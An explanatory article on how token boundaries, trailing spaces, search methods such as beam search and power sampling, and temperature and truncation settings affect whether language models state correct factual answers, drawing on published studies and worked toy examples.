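Token boundaries can change which facts a model states, mainly when a prompt ends partway through what would normally be a single token. Even a trailing space can make a familiar continuation almost impossible for a model to write. This rarely happens in English chat, and good remedies exist. It is less clear whether splitting a name into many tokens makes it harder for a model to state.

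### One standard sequence per string

Most language models split text into tokens with byte-pair encoding. To build the vocabulary, developers start with single bytes, the units in which computers store characters. They merge the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text, add the result to the vocabulary, and repeat until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order to new text, so it always splits a given string the same way.

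In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) use "canonical encoding" for the token sequence a tokenizer produces from a string. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, always splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", although "Th" and "ing" are also in its vocabulary. The sequence "Th", "ing" spells the same word but is non-canonical, so it never appears in training.

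*SuperBPE* (2025) gives a small example of this problem. Suppose the only tokens are A, B and AB. The tokenizer writes AB whenever the letter B follows the letter A, so the token B never follows the token A in the training data. If a prompt ends in "A", the model will treat B as an impossible continuation, however often the letter B follows the letter A in the text.

Most tokenizers prevent this between English words by splitting the text before each space, so the space is grouped with the next word. An English prompt that ends in a complete word with no trailing space therefore ends at a token boundary.

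### What a trailing space does

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Washington State is". Its last token is " is", and the model can continue with " Olymp", the first token of " Olympia", as in training text.

If the prompt ends in a space, its last token is a lone space. To space the answer correctly, the model then has to write "Olymp", because " Olymp" would put a second space in the text. But in training, the tokenizer always attached a space to the word after it, so the model learned that a lone space comes before something else, such as another space. The model is therefore unlikely to write "Olymp".

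*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in GPT-2 with a proverb. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", the token " one" had a probability of 0.98, and greedy decoding completed the proverb correctly. When the prompt ended with a space, the probability of "one" was 0.0000005, and the model wrote about the "ills of the world" instead. Completing a proverb tests memory, so a trailing space could plausibly change a factual answer in the same way.

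The layers have learned how the tokenizer usually splits text as well as the language itself, and after a lone space they produce a hidden state that gives "one" a low score. The model still encodes the proverb, and the failure doesn't show that the unembedding can't rank "one" first.

A prompt that stops in the middle of a word has the same problem. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, prompted Llama 3.2 1B with "natural language processin". The model gave "g" a probability of only 0.002, although it gave the whole token " processing" 0.788 after "natural language".

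### Where it happens in practice

Few people end an English prompt in the middle of a word, and chat systems put special markers between the question and the reply. Xu and colleagues therefore looked for prompts that end at a natural point but still cut a token in two. Chinese has no spaces between words, and 14% to 25% of its word boundaries fell inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In German, which joins words into compounds, the range was 3% to 38%. In code, more than half of the punctuation marks ended inside a longer token for every tokenizer except Gemma's.

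They then asked models to copy a sentence and gave them its beginning, cut at one of these boundaries. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B continued correctly. For the second row, they moved the cut back to the previous token boundary. The last two rows show the results of two remedies.

| Qwen3-32B | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut inside a token | 15.4% | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Cut at a token boundary | 93.9% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
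| Cut inside a token, with token healing | 99.1% | 83.2% | 94.1% |
| Cut inside a token, with ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and often did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned the tokenizer's usual patterns more thoroughly.

Only some of these errors would change a fact. In one Chinese sentence, the model left out the equivalent of "a", which still counted as an error. But in a German sentence about a path with stone steps ("Steinstufen"), the supplied text ended in "Stein" and the model continued with "platten", which changed the steps to slabs. When the supplied text ended at the token boundary, after "Ste", the model copied the word correctly.

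The problem can also distort measurements of what a model knows. Suppose researchers end every question with "Answer: ", including the trailing space, and compare the accuracy of the model's replies with that of a probe that reads the hidden state after a complete, normally tokenised answer. The space could make the replies less accurate without affecting the probe, and the difference would look like hidden knowledge.

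### Backing up to the last boundary

Token healing removes the last token of the prompt and lets the model choose a new one, but only from tokens that begin with the removed text. In the Washington example, it removes the lone space and allows only tokens that start with a space. " Olymp" is one of them, so the model can answer normally.

Token healing backs up by one token, which is not always enough. GPT-2 splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". Token healing removes the "l", but the most probable replacement is "l" again, and the model goes on to write "worlwide". *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* (2024) extends the method to back up by more than one token.

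In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on English passages cut at random places. Without a remedy, OLMo 2 1B predicted the next character correctly 29.5% of the time. Backing up one token raised this to 71.6%, and backing up two raised it to 76.3%, but backing up four gave 75.4%. They suspect that longer backtracking often makes the model split the end of the prompt in an unusual way.

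### Exact probabilities for text

Exact methods don't have to guess how far to back up. They start from a definition of what the user wants:

P(continuation | prompt) = P(text begins with prompt + continuation) / P(text begins with prompt)

Each probability on the right is the total probability of all token sequences that spell the required text, including those whose last token extends beyond it. For "Hello, worl", GPT-2 has 36,608 such sequences. One of them, which ends in " world", has 98% of the total, so "d" is by far the most likely next letter.

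The number of token sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, so Vieira and colleagues keep only the most probable ones, which makes their practical method approximate. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) shows that a model over tokens can be converted into a statistically equivalent model over bytes. Hayase and colleagues' ByteSampler does this quickly by considering only canonical sequences, so its results are exact except for the probability that the model gives to non-canonical ones.

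ByteSampler predicted 81.6% of next characters correctly on the randomly cut English passages. With Qwen3 1.7B on Chinese text, it predicted 52.7% correctly, compared with 49.2% for token healing and 32.8% with no correction. Correcting only the end of the prompt took no measurable extra time, while generating a whole text byte by byte took nearly five times as long as normal.

These methods restore the answer the model would have given without the awkward boundary. Generating byte by byte can also change the answer to a normal prompt, because greedy decoding then picks the most probable next byte instead of the most probable token. In the earlier question about Saint Basil's Cathedral, greedy decoding chose "Mos", although "Saint" and "St" together had more probability. A byte-level decoder would add up the probabilities of the tokens that start with "S" and would probably choose that letter,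 then continue towards "Saint". It could also choose a wrong answer if several wrong names shared a first letter. On a code-completion test, byte-level and token-level greedy decoding performed almost identically, at 82.4% and 82.0%.

### Probability outside the canonical sequence

A model gives some probability to every token sequence that spells a string, including sequences it has never seen. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, counted 52 ways to spell the word "Tokens" with Llama 2's vocabulary and more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to spell the paper's abstract. They proved that computing the exact sum of the probabilities of all these sequences is #P-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Their estimates of the sum from random sampling were usually almost the same as the probability of the canonical sequence alone.

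Some rare words are exceptions. Gemma's tokenizer splits " tongueless" into " tong", "uel" and "ess", but this canonical sequence had only 47% of the word's probability, while the more natural split into " tongue" and "less" had 52%. For "Hypnopaturist", the canonical sequence had 0.04%.

Hayase and colleagues measured the total probability of non-canonical next tokens by removing them and rescaling the rest. In OLMo 2 1B, this lowered the loss by 0.00029 per byte. At about 4.5 bytes per token, non-canonical tokens therefore had roughly 0.13% of the probability at each step, compared with about 0.09% in the 7-billion-parameter model.

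If the rate stayed at 0.13%, nearly half of all 500-token samples would contain at least one non-canonical step. This fits another finding by Geh and colleagues, that longer samples were less often fully canonical. Most of the non-canonical samples were not English, and many contained code.

Vieira and colleagues found a much larger effect. On 4,000 bytes of Wikipedia text, summing over sequences reduced the average number of bits Llama 3.1 8B needed to encode a byte from 0.66 to 0.53. But Hayase and colleagues later compared that method with ByteSampler, which ignores non-canonical sequences, on 10,000 passages. With Llama 3 1B, both had a loss of 0.986 per byte. The larger sample suggests that non-canonical sequences matter little for the next byte, at least after the 100 bytes of context used in that test.

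Summing over token sequences could rarely reverse the ranking of two short answers. In the toy model, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.49 and "Olympia" 0.38. Even if "Seattle" gained nothing, "Olympia" could overtake it only if at least 22% of the total probability of "Olympia" lay outside its canonical sequence. A rate of 0.13% per token is far too small for that.

When a non-canonical sequence has most of the probability, the model can write that sequence, and the reader still sees "tongueless". Researchers who score an answer only by its canonical sequence miss that probability and could wrongly conclude that the model assigns the answer a low probability.

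Geh and colleagues improved the accuracy of Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and a small Mamba model on question-answering tests by combining scores from several tokenisations. They used a weighted mixture of the scores rather than the sum that gives the true probability of the text. Their results show that rescoring an answer under different token splits can provide extra evidence, much as trying different wordings can, but they do not show that the models would have written different answers.

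### Unusual tokens in the question

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models understand text with non-canonical tokenization. They split the words of a prompt either randomly into smaller tokens than usual or into single characters. The table shows the accuracy of three instruction-tuned models on WikidataQA, where models complete factual statements, and on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

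| Model and test | Canonical | Random | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, WikidataQA | 81.2% | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WikidataQA | 78.6% | 66.2% | 60.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B, WikidataQA | 73.2% | 44.4% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 70.0% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 76.6% | 66.8% | 63.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B, TriviaQA | 70.0% | 47.8% | 35.2% |

This experiment changed only the input. The models still wrote their answers in canonical tokens, so the results measure how well they could read a question split into non-canonical tokens, not whether they could state a fact in such tokens. The copying test of Xu and colleagues comes closer to measuring that, because the cut forced models to finish a word in a non-canonical way. Qwen models did well at reading the split questions and very badly at the copying test, although the two tests used different versions of Qwen.

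Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, often produced misspelled nonsense after character-level prompts. They could still repeat an unusually split word correctly about 91% of the time, so they had recognised it. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models process such text as if it were misspelled and that base models imitate the apparent errors. Instruction tuning avoids this by separating the question from the reply. When the researchers trained a model on the same instructions and responses without a template to mark where the reply began, it failed to write coherent text.

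### Do long or unusual answers suffer?

Rare names usually have more tokens than common ones. If models state them less accurately, the cause could be the extra tokens or that the training data contains less about the people and places they name. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare answers that are equally common in the training data but differ in their number of tokens.

None of the experiments described here makes that comparison, so they don't show whether token count itself lowers factual accuracy. In theory it need not, since splitting a name into more tokens only splits its probability into more factors. If "ia" is certain to follow "Olymp", the extra token doesn't lower the name's probability. Some splits may still be harder for models to learn.

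Evidence on names from other languages is also indirect. In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026) put people's names into short stories that led to a factual question. In one, a person travels to a country and needs to know its official language. In English prompts, replacing English names with Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese ones in Latin letters changed the accuracy of nine models by only about one percentage point. In prompts in each of the five languages, using real names in their original script instead of invented ones had no consistent effect. But the names were never part of the answer, and Liu and colleagues did not measure how many tokens the names had.

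The way digits are grouped can greatly affect a model's calculations. Llama 3.1 splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, as people do with commas. This raised the model's accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%. Again, they changed how the question was split, and the task requires calculation rather than memory.

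Grouping could also affect which year a model states. Suppose a model gives 1907 a probability of 0.30, 1912 a probability of 0.25 and 1914 a probability of 0.20, with the rest spread thinly over other decades. If each year is one token, greedy decoding writes 1907. Llama 3.1 would write the first three digits as one token, and "191" has a higher total probability (0.45) than "190" (0.30). It would then add "2" and state 1912, although 1907 is the most probable year in both cases.

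A controlled experiment could measure how much these effects matter. Researchers could invent facts about fictional people, randomly assign answers of one, two or four tokens, and train a model on each fact equally often. They could then compare the model's written answers with a probe's ability to recognise the right ones, as with the models of different output ranks. This would show whether extra tokens make facts harder to learn or only harder to state.

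## Is the most probable answer the right one?

A model's most probable answer to a factual question can be wrong, so finding it more reliably doesn't always make the model more accurate. A more thorough search helps when the right answer is the most probable one but greedy decoding misses it. Greedy decoding missed the year 1907 because 1912 and 1914 shared a first token, which was more probable than the first token of 1907. For short answers, a search that keeps only a few candidates is usually enough to find the most probable one.

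### Keeping more than one candidate

Suppose a model has to name the capital of California. It gives the first token "San" a probability of 0.5, "Sac" 0.4 and "Los" 0.1.

| First token | Second token | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|
| San (0.5) | Francisco (0.40) | 0.200 |
| San (0.5) | Diego (0.35) | 0.175 |
| San (0.5) | Jose (0.25) | 0.125 |
| Sac (0.4) | ramento (0.90) | 0.360 |
| Sac (0.4) | anything else (0.10) | 0.040 |
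| Los (0.1) | Angeles (1.00) | 0.100 |

Greedy decoding first picks "San", which has the highest probability at that step because the names of three cities begin with it. It then picks "Francisco" and ends with an answer of probability 0.20, even though "Sacramento" has probability 0.36.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of candidates, called beams, at every step. With two beams, it keeps "San" (0.5) and "Sac" (0.4) after the first step and drops "Los". It then extends both with every possible token and keeps the two most probable results, "Sacramento" (0.36) and "San Francisco" (0.20). The search stops when its most probable candidate is complete, so it outputs "Sacramento".

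A search with two beams would have found "Sacramento". The beginning of an answer is always at least as probable as the whole answer, so "Sacramento" has a probability of at least 0.36 at every step of the search. Three competing candidates can't all have a probability that high, because the total would exceed one, so "Sacramento" is always among the top two. By the same argument, a search with K beams always finds the most probable answer if its probability is above 1/(K + 1). With one beam, this is the 50% rule for greedy decoding that Meyer and colleagues pointed out. With ten beams, a probability of 9.1% is enough.

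### Empty translations

The mode is the single most probable complete output. Before chatbots, researchers studied it mainly in machine translation, where beam search was the standard decoding method. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found the exact mode of an English-to-German translation model for each of 2,169 English sentences.

Their search works because adding a token always lowers an output's probability. Once it has found "Sacramento" at 0.36, for example, it can discard "Los" at 0.10 and everything that begins with it. It still has to extend "San", at 0.5, but can discard the three cities as soon as it reaches them.

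Greedy decoding missed the mode, the most probable translation, for 73.6% of the sentences, and beam search with ten beams missed it for 57.7%. But exact search, which always finds the mode, produced far worse translations. It scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, while beam search scored 30.3. For 51.8% of the sentences, the mode was an empty translation. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports a smaller effect of the same kind. Quality peaked at ten beams, and wider searches produced translations that were too short.

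Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, which they said was biased towards short outputs. When they required each translation to be at least a quarter as long as the original, many of the most probable translations were still far too short.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, instead blamed the practice of choosing the most probable translation (the mode). A sentence has a huge number of acceptable translations, which share the probability, but only one empty translation. The empty one can therefore be the mode even if the model hardly ever produces it. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from their own models. For most sentences, none of the 1,000 was empty, and for the rest, about one was. On German and English news, the 1,000 samples covered less than a tenth of the total probability on average.

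Stahlberg and Byrne's beam search results support this view. Even with 100 beams, the search missed the mode for 53.6% of their sentences, so by the rule above, each of those modes had a probability of at most 1%.

Eikema and Aziz recommended choosing the output that is most similar, on average, to other samples from the model:

best output = the h that maximises (u(y₁, h) + … + u(y_S, h)) / S

Here y₁ to y_S are random samples and u measures how similar two texts are. This method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, never favours an empty translation, because an empty text resembles none of the others. With 30 samples, it scored about as well as beam search on average. It did better for Nepali and Sinhala, which had little training data, and worse for German.

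If u is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, the method tries to select the most probable text. If u is 1 for any two texts that give the same answer, the method adds up the probabilities of the different spellings of each answer, much like the grouping rule of Yeom and colleagues.

### Questions with one right answer

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argued that even a perfect model of its training text can have a bad mode. Suppose a prompt has N equally likely good outputs, and a share ε of the training examples contains one of M equally likely bad outputs instead. A bad output becomes the mode when

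ε > 1 / (1 + N/M)

Suppose a sentence has 20 good translations, all equally likely, and 10 bad ones, also equally likely. More than a third of the examples would have to be bad for a bad translation to be the most probable. But if a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts and 10 bad ones, a share of about 8 bad examples in 10³⁰ is enough.

Short factual answers are much safer under the same formula. If a question has one accepted answer and ten possible bad outputs, N/M is 0.1, and a bad output becomes the mode only if about 91% of the examples are bad. If the bad examples all repeat one mistake, M is 1 and the threshold falls to half. For example, if most texts that name Washington State's capital give it as Seattle, a perfect model of those texts will have "Seattle" as its mode.

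Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, with 1,000 instructions. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of them. Most of the others were factual questions with a single answer, such as the name of Google's email service. The most probable response was empty for only 16% of instructions with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions of the model trained further on instructions or conversations.

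LLaMA-7B gave an empty reply a probability of about 0.0001 on average. A short answer with a probability of 0.36 is far more likely than that, but any single wording of a paragraph is less likely if the model could word it in millions of ways. Even when the most probable reply isn't empty, it can be useless, and LLaMA's often just repeated the prompt.

Researchers still disagree about why the mode, a model's most probable output, can be bad. Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, considers every existing explanation incomplete and emphasises how hard it is for a model to generalise to unseen contexts. Eikema doesn't rule out good modes but argues that we should not expect them. For a short factual answer, a bad mode is rarely empty and is more likely to be a wrong name that the model gives more probability than the right one.

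### Probability and correctness at four levels

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, measured how closely probability tracks correctness in models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. They compared eight decoding methods:

- Low-temperature sampling, top-k, top-p and ε-sampling adjust the probabilities of single tokens in favour of the likelier ones.
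- Beam search and best-of-N aim for the mode. Best-of-N draws N complete outputs and keeps the most probable.
- Scalable power sampling and power-SMC favour probable outputs as a whole, by a rule explained below.

The six benchmarks were MATH500 (competition maths), GPQA (science), MMLU (here algebra, anatomy and astronomy), MedQA (medicine), HumanEval (programming) and IFEval (following instructions).

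Zenn and Geiping first kept the model, method and benchmark fixed and compared outputs for different questions. More probable outputs were usually correct more often, especially in models with training beyond the base stage. The link was strongest on MATH500. On IFEval, base models' more probable outputs were correct less often. The decoding method made little difference to these results. The correlations look stronger than they would for single outputs, because Zenn and Geiping sorted the outputs into ten groups by probability and correlated the group averages.

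Varying the settings of each method, for example by drawing 32 outputs instead of 8 in best-of-N, nearly always produced more probable outputs, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose.

Zenn and Geiping used sampling at a low temperature of 0.25 as their baseline. No other method reliably beat it across models and benchmarks, even when they picked each method's best setting after seeing the results.

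Finally, they compared 32 outputs for each question. The correlation between probability and correctness was positive for some questions and negative for others, and averaged about zero on every benchmark except MATH500. It tended to be higher for questions the model usually got right.

The first result is consistent with the others. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 as the capital of France, and "Seattle" 0.49 as the capital of Washington. The wrong answer has the lower probability, so comparing probabilities across questions can help detect errors. But a decoding method has to choose between answers to the same question, and "Seattle" is more probable than the correct answer, "Olympia".

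The outputs also contained reasoning, which makes the probability of an output a poor measure of how probable its final answer is. A model can reach the same answer a by many different reasoning texts r, so

P(a | q) = sum over all r of P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

The most probable text may end in a wrong answer even when texts ending in the right answer have most of the total probability. A majority vote over many samples estimates each answer's total probability. For low-temperature samples, Zenn and Geiping generally got worse results when they weighted each vote by the probability of its text than when they counted votes equally. Wang and Zhou found that choosing the most probable of ten outputs per maths problem did worse than greedy decoding, which fits this explanation.

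These results are weaker evidence about beam search on short answers. Zenn and Geiping used at most three beams, and their software divided each candidate's score by its length. Their beam search therefore favoured long outputs, which were often less probable than those from low-temperature sampling.

The full text of Zenn and Geiping's paper reports no consistent difference in accuracy between best-of-N and power sampling, and beam search usually failed to find more probable outputs. These results don't support the clear division in the abstract they published earlier with the machine-learning conference ICML. The abstract says that power sampling often produces outputs that are more probable and more correct than the baseline, while beam search and best-of-N often produce more probable but less correct ones.

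### Sampling from the power distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed power sampling as a way to get better reasoning from a model without further training. It raises the probability of every complete output s to a power α and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p_α(s | q) = p(s | q)^α / (sum over all outputs s′ of p(s′ | q)^α)

Low-temperature sampling applies the same power to each token separately and rescales at every step. The question about California shows the difference. With α = 4, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.25, the probabilities become:

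| Answer | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacramento | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| San Francisco | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| San Diego | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| San Jose | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Los Angeles | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Low temperature makes the right answer less likely because it increases the lead of the token "San", whose probability is then split among three cities. The power distribution compares the probabilities of the full city names. As α grows, low-temperature sampling approaches greedy decoding, while power sampling approaches the mode, which is the most probable complete answer.

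Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly for long outputs, because the sum covers every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly revising a draft. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, and the algorithm picks a random position in the draft and has the model rewrite everything from there. It accepts the new version with probability

min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)])

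where q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new version from the old one. After ten such attempts, the model adds the next block. If the draft says "San Francisco" and ordinary sampling from the start proposes "Sacramento", the ratio is (0.36/0.20)³, or about 5.8, so the algorithm always accepts. It would accept the reverse change only 17% of the time.

The table gives the accuracy of three models on MATH500 and GPQA. The last column is for versions of these models trained on maths problems with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers.

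| Model and benchmark | Ordinary | Low temperature | Power | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

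Low temperature alone accounts for most of the improvement in five of the six rows. The GPQA set has only 198 questions, so power sampling's lead over low temperature for Qwen2.5-7B amounts to three questions. Accuracy on MATH500 was highest at α = 4 and slightly lower beyond it, so pushing further towards the mode didn't help. Power sampling also generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler that draws from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster and matched or beat the original sampler in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

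*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gains in an independent test. On three base models, power sampling raised accuracy on MATH500 by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points over ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. But with eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling. Power sampling solved only two problems that ordinary sampling missed, so most of the improvement came from solving the same problems more consistently.

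Power sampling brought no consistent gain on the harder problems of AIME, a mathematics competition. The share of outputs without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text can be very probable, because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the tokens that decide whether Qwen3-4B-Base solves an AIME problem. They let the base model write each solution, but wherever its top token differed from that of a version trained with reinforcement learning, they used the trained version's token. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained version's 19.3%. When they started the solution with the trained version's usual first word but used the base model's top token at later disagreements, accuracy reached only 14.7%. A harder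 search using the base model's probabilities may therefore not find the better solution.

### When a harder search helps

In the toy model, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.49 and the right answer, "Olympia", has 0.38. Greedy decoding and beam search with two beams both return "Seattle". Best-of-N becomes more likely to return "Seattle" as it draws more samples. Power sampling with α = 4 lowers the chance of "Olympia" from 38% to about 27%. The hidden state carries evidence for the right answer, but every method that favours probable outputs makes the model less likely to state it. Ordinary sampling would produce "Olympia" more often, but something other than probability, such as a probe, would then have to select it from the samples.

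Translation researchers distinguish these two kinds of mistake. In a search error, the decoding method misses the most probable output. In a model error, the model gives a worse output a higher probability than a better one. For factual questions, researchers can tell which kind would remain after a perfect search by comparing the probability of the wrong answer that greedy decoding produced with that of the right answer. If the wrong answer is more probable, as with "Seattle", no search for the most probable output will produce the right one. If the right answer is more probable, as with "Sacramento", greedy decoding made a search error, and a wider search will correct it unless a third answer is more probable still.

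Search errors can occur only when the most probable answer has a probability of at most one half. They are most likely when several wrong answers share a first token and the right answer starts differently. Gekhman and colleagues found such errors even among short names. But when Sok and colleagues searched over first characters, accuracy improved little, which suggests that model errors are more common.

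## Which answers do temperature and truncated sampling remove?

Sampling can produce an answer that a search for the most probable output would never return, but most systems don't sample from the model's full distribution. They change the temperature, which makes improbable answers rarer or more common, and often truncate the distribution, which makes some answers impossible. Under the recommended settings of several current models, a correct answer whose first token has a 3% probability may have no chance of appearing.

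### Five rules and one question

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Turkey, and each city name is a single token. The model gives "Istanbul" a probability of 0.62, "Izmir" 0.20, "Bursa" 0.08, "Antalya" 0.06 and the right answer, "Ankara", 0.03. Another 100 tokens have a probability of 0.0001 each.

Temperature sampling divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

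p_T(i) = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + … + p_V^(1/T))

A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and one above 1 evens out the probabilities. Zenn and Geiping point out that a low temperature makes improbable tokens even less likely but doesn't remove them. A temperature of zero, which is greedy decoding, does remove them.

Truncated sampling keeps some tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales. The rules differ in which tokens they keep:

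- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose total probability reaches p.
- Epsilon sampling keeps tokens whose probability is above a fixed number ε.
- Min-p keeps tokens whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

| Rule | Setting | Tokens left | Probability of "Ankara" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 (no change) | 105 | 3.0% |
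| Temperature | 0.5 | 105 | 0.2% |
| Temperature | 1.5 | 105 | 5.6% |
| Top-k | 20 | 20 | 3.0% |
| Top-k | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Top-p | 0.98 | 5 | 3.0% |
| Top-p | 0.95 | 4 | 0 |
| Epsilon | 0.0009 | 5 | 3.0% |
| Epsilon | 0.05 | 4 | 0 |
| Min-p | 0.02 | 5 | 3.0% |
| Min-p | 0.1 | 3 | 0 |

Top-p at 0.95 removes "Ankara" because the probabilities of the four cities above it total 0.96. Min-p at 0.1 also removes "Ankara", along with every other token below 0.062, a tenth of the probability of "Istanbul". If "Istanbul" had a probability of only 0.25, the same setting would keep "Ankara". Epsilon sampling is the only one of the truncation rules that keeps or removes a token based on its own probability alone.

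Temperature can also change which answers top-p removes. If the software applies the temperature first, a top-p of 0.98 keeps "Ankara" at a temperature of 1 but removes it at 0.5, because the three most likely cities then have 99% of the probability.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists the recommended settings it used for several open models. The last column applies those settings to the question about Turkey.

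| Models | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | "Ankara" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 20 | impossible |
| Gemma 4 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 64 | impossible |
| OLMo | 0.6 | 0.95 | not listed | impossible |
| GPT-OSS | 1.0 | 1.0 | not listed | 3.0% |

Only a reply that begins with "Ankara" is impossible. The name may be much more probable after an opening such as "The capital is" or after some reasoning.

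### Rare and impossible answers

If an answer has probability p in each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Probability of the answer | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 ("Ankara", no change) | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.00207 ("Ankara", temperature 0.5) | 2% | 19% | 87% | over 99.9% |
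| 0.001 | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0 ("Ankara", top-p 0.95) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An answer with probability p has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 3/p draws. At a temperature of 0.5, "Ankara" takes about 1,450 draws instead of about 100, so a patient user would still find it. A top-p of 0.95 removes "Ankara" entirely, so it never appears, however many draws the user makes.

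If an answer never appears in n samples, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/n. So when a report says that a right answer never appeared in 1,000 samples, the answer could still have a probability of up to about 0.003. We also can't tell from the samples alone whether the model gave the answer too little probability or the decoding rule removed it.

### Why systems truncate

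A long text is likely to contain at least one improbable token, even though each one is rarely sampled. If tokens that don't fit have a total probability of 1% at each step, a 500-token text has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one of them.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain where this probability comes from. The training loss grows without limit as the probability of the actual next word approaches zero. A model therefore hedges by giving every word a little probability. They describe its output as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one:

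P_model = λ × P_true + (1 − λ) × P_uniform-like

Truncation is meant to undo this smoothing. To show what happens without it, Hewitt and colleagues mixed a uniform distribution into a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. The model's text was locally coherent until it drew a word that had never followed the previous four in training. That put the model in a context it had no data for, and the rest of the text was nonsense.

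Hewitt et al. also argue that top-p removes too many words when one word has most of the probability. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so a top-p of 0.95 removes "'s" and "was". A fixed probability threshold ε of 0.0003 would keep more of these continuations, but it removes too many words after "The", which thousands of words can follow. Their own rule, eta sampling, therefore lowers the threshold when the distribution is spread out.

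### What a threshold can guarantee

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that a high enough threshold removes every token that cannot come next in real text. Suppose the model never gives a token less than e^(−δ) times its true probability. Any excess probability on one token must come from the others, and the others can lose at most a share 1 − e^(−δ) of their total. No token's probability can therefore be too high by more than

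1 − e^(−δ)

A token above this threshold must have a true probability greater than zero. For example, if the model never underestimates any token by more than 2%, the threshold is 0.02, and "Ankara" passes if the model gives it a probability of 0.03.

Nobody knows the value of δ. Finlayson and colleagues prove an upper limit on it, which depends on the lowest probability the model gives any token. If that probability is one in a billion, the guaranteed threshold is 0.999999999, which would remove almost every token. In practice, users have to choose a threshold by experiment.

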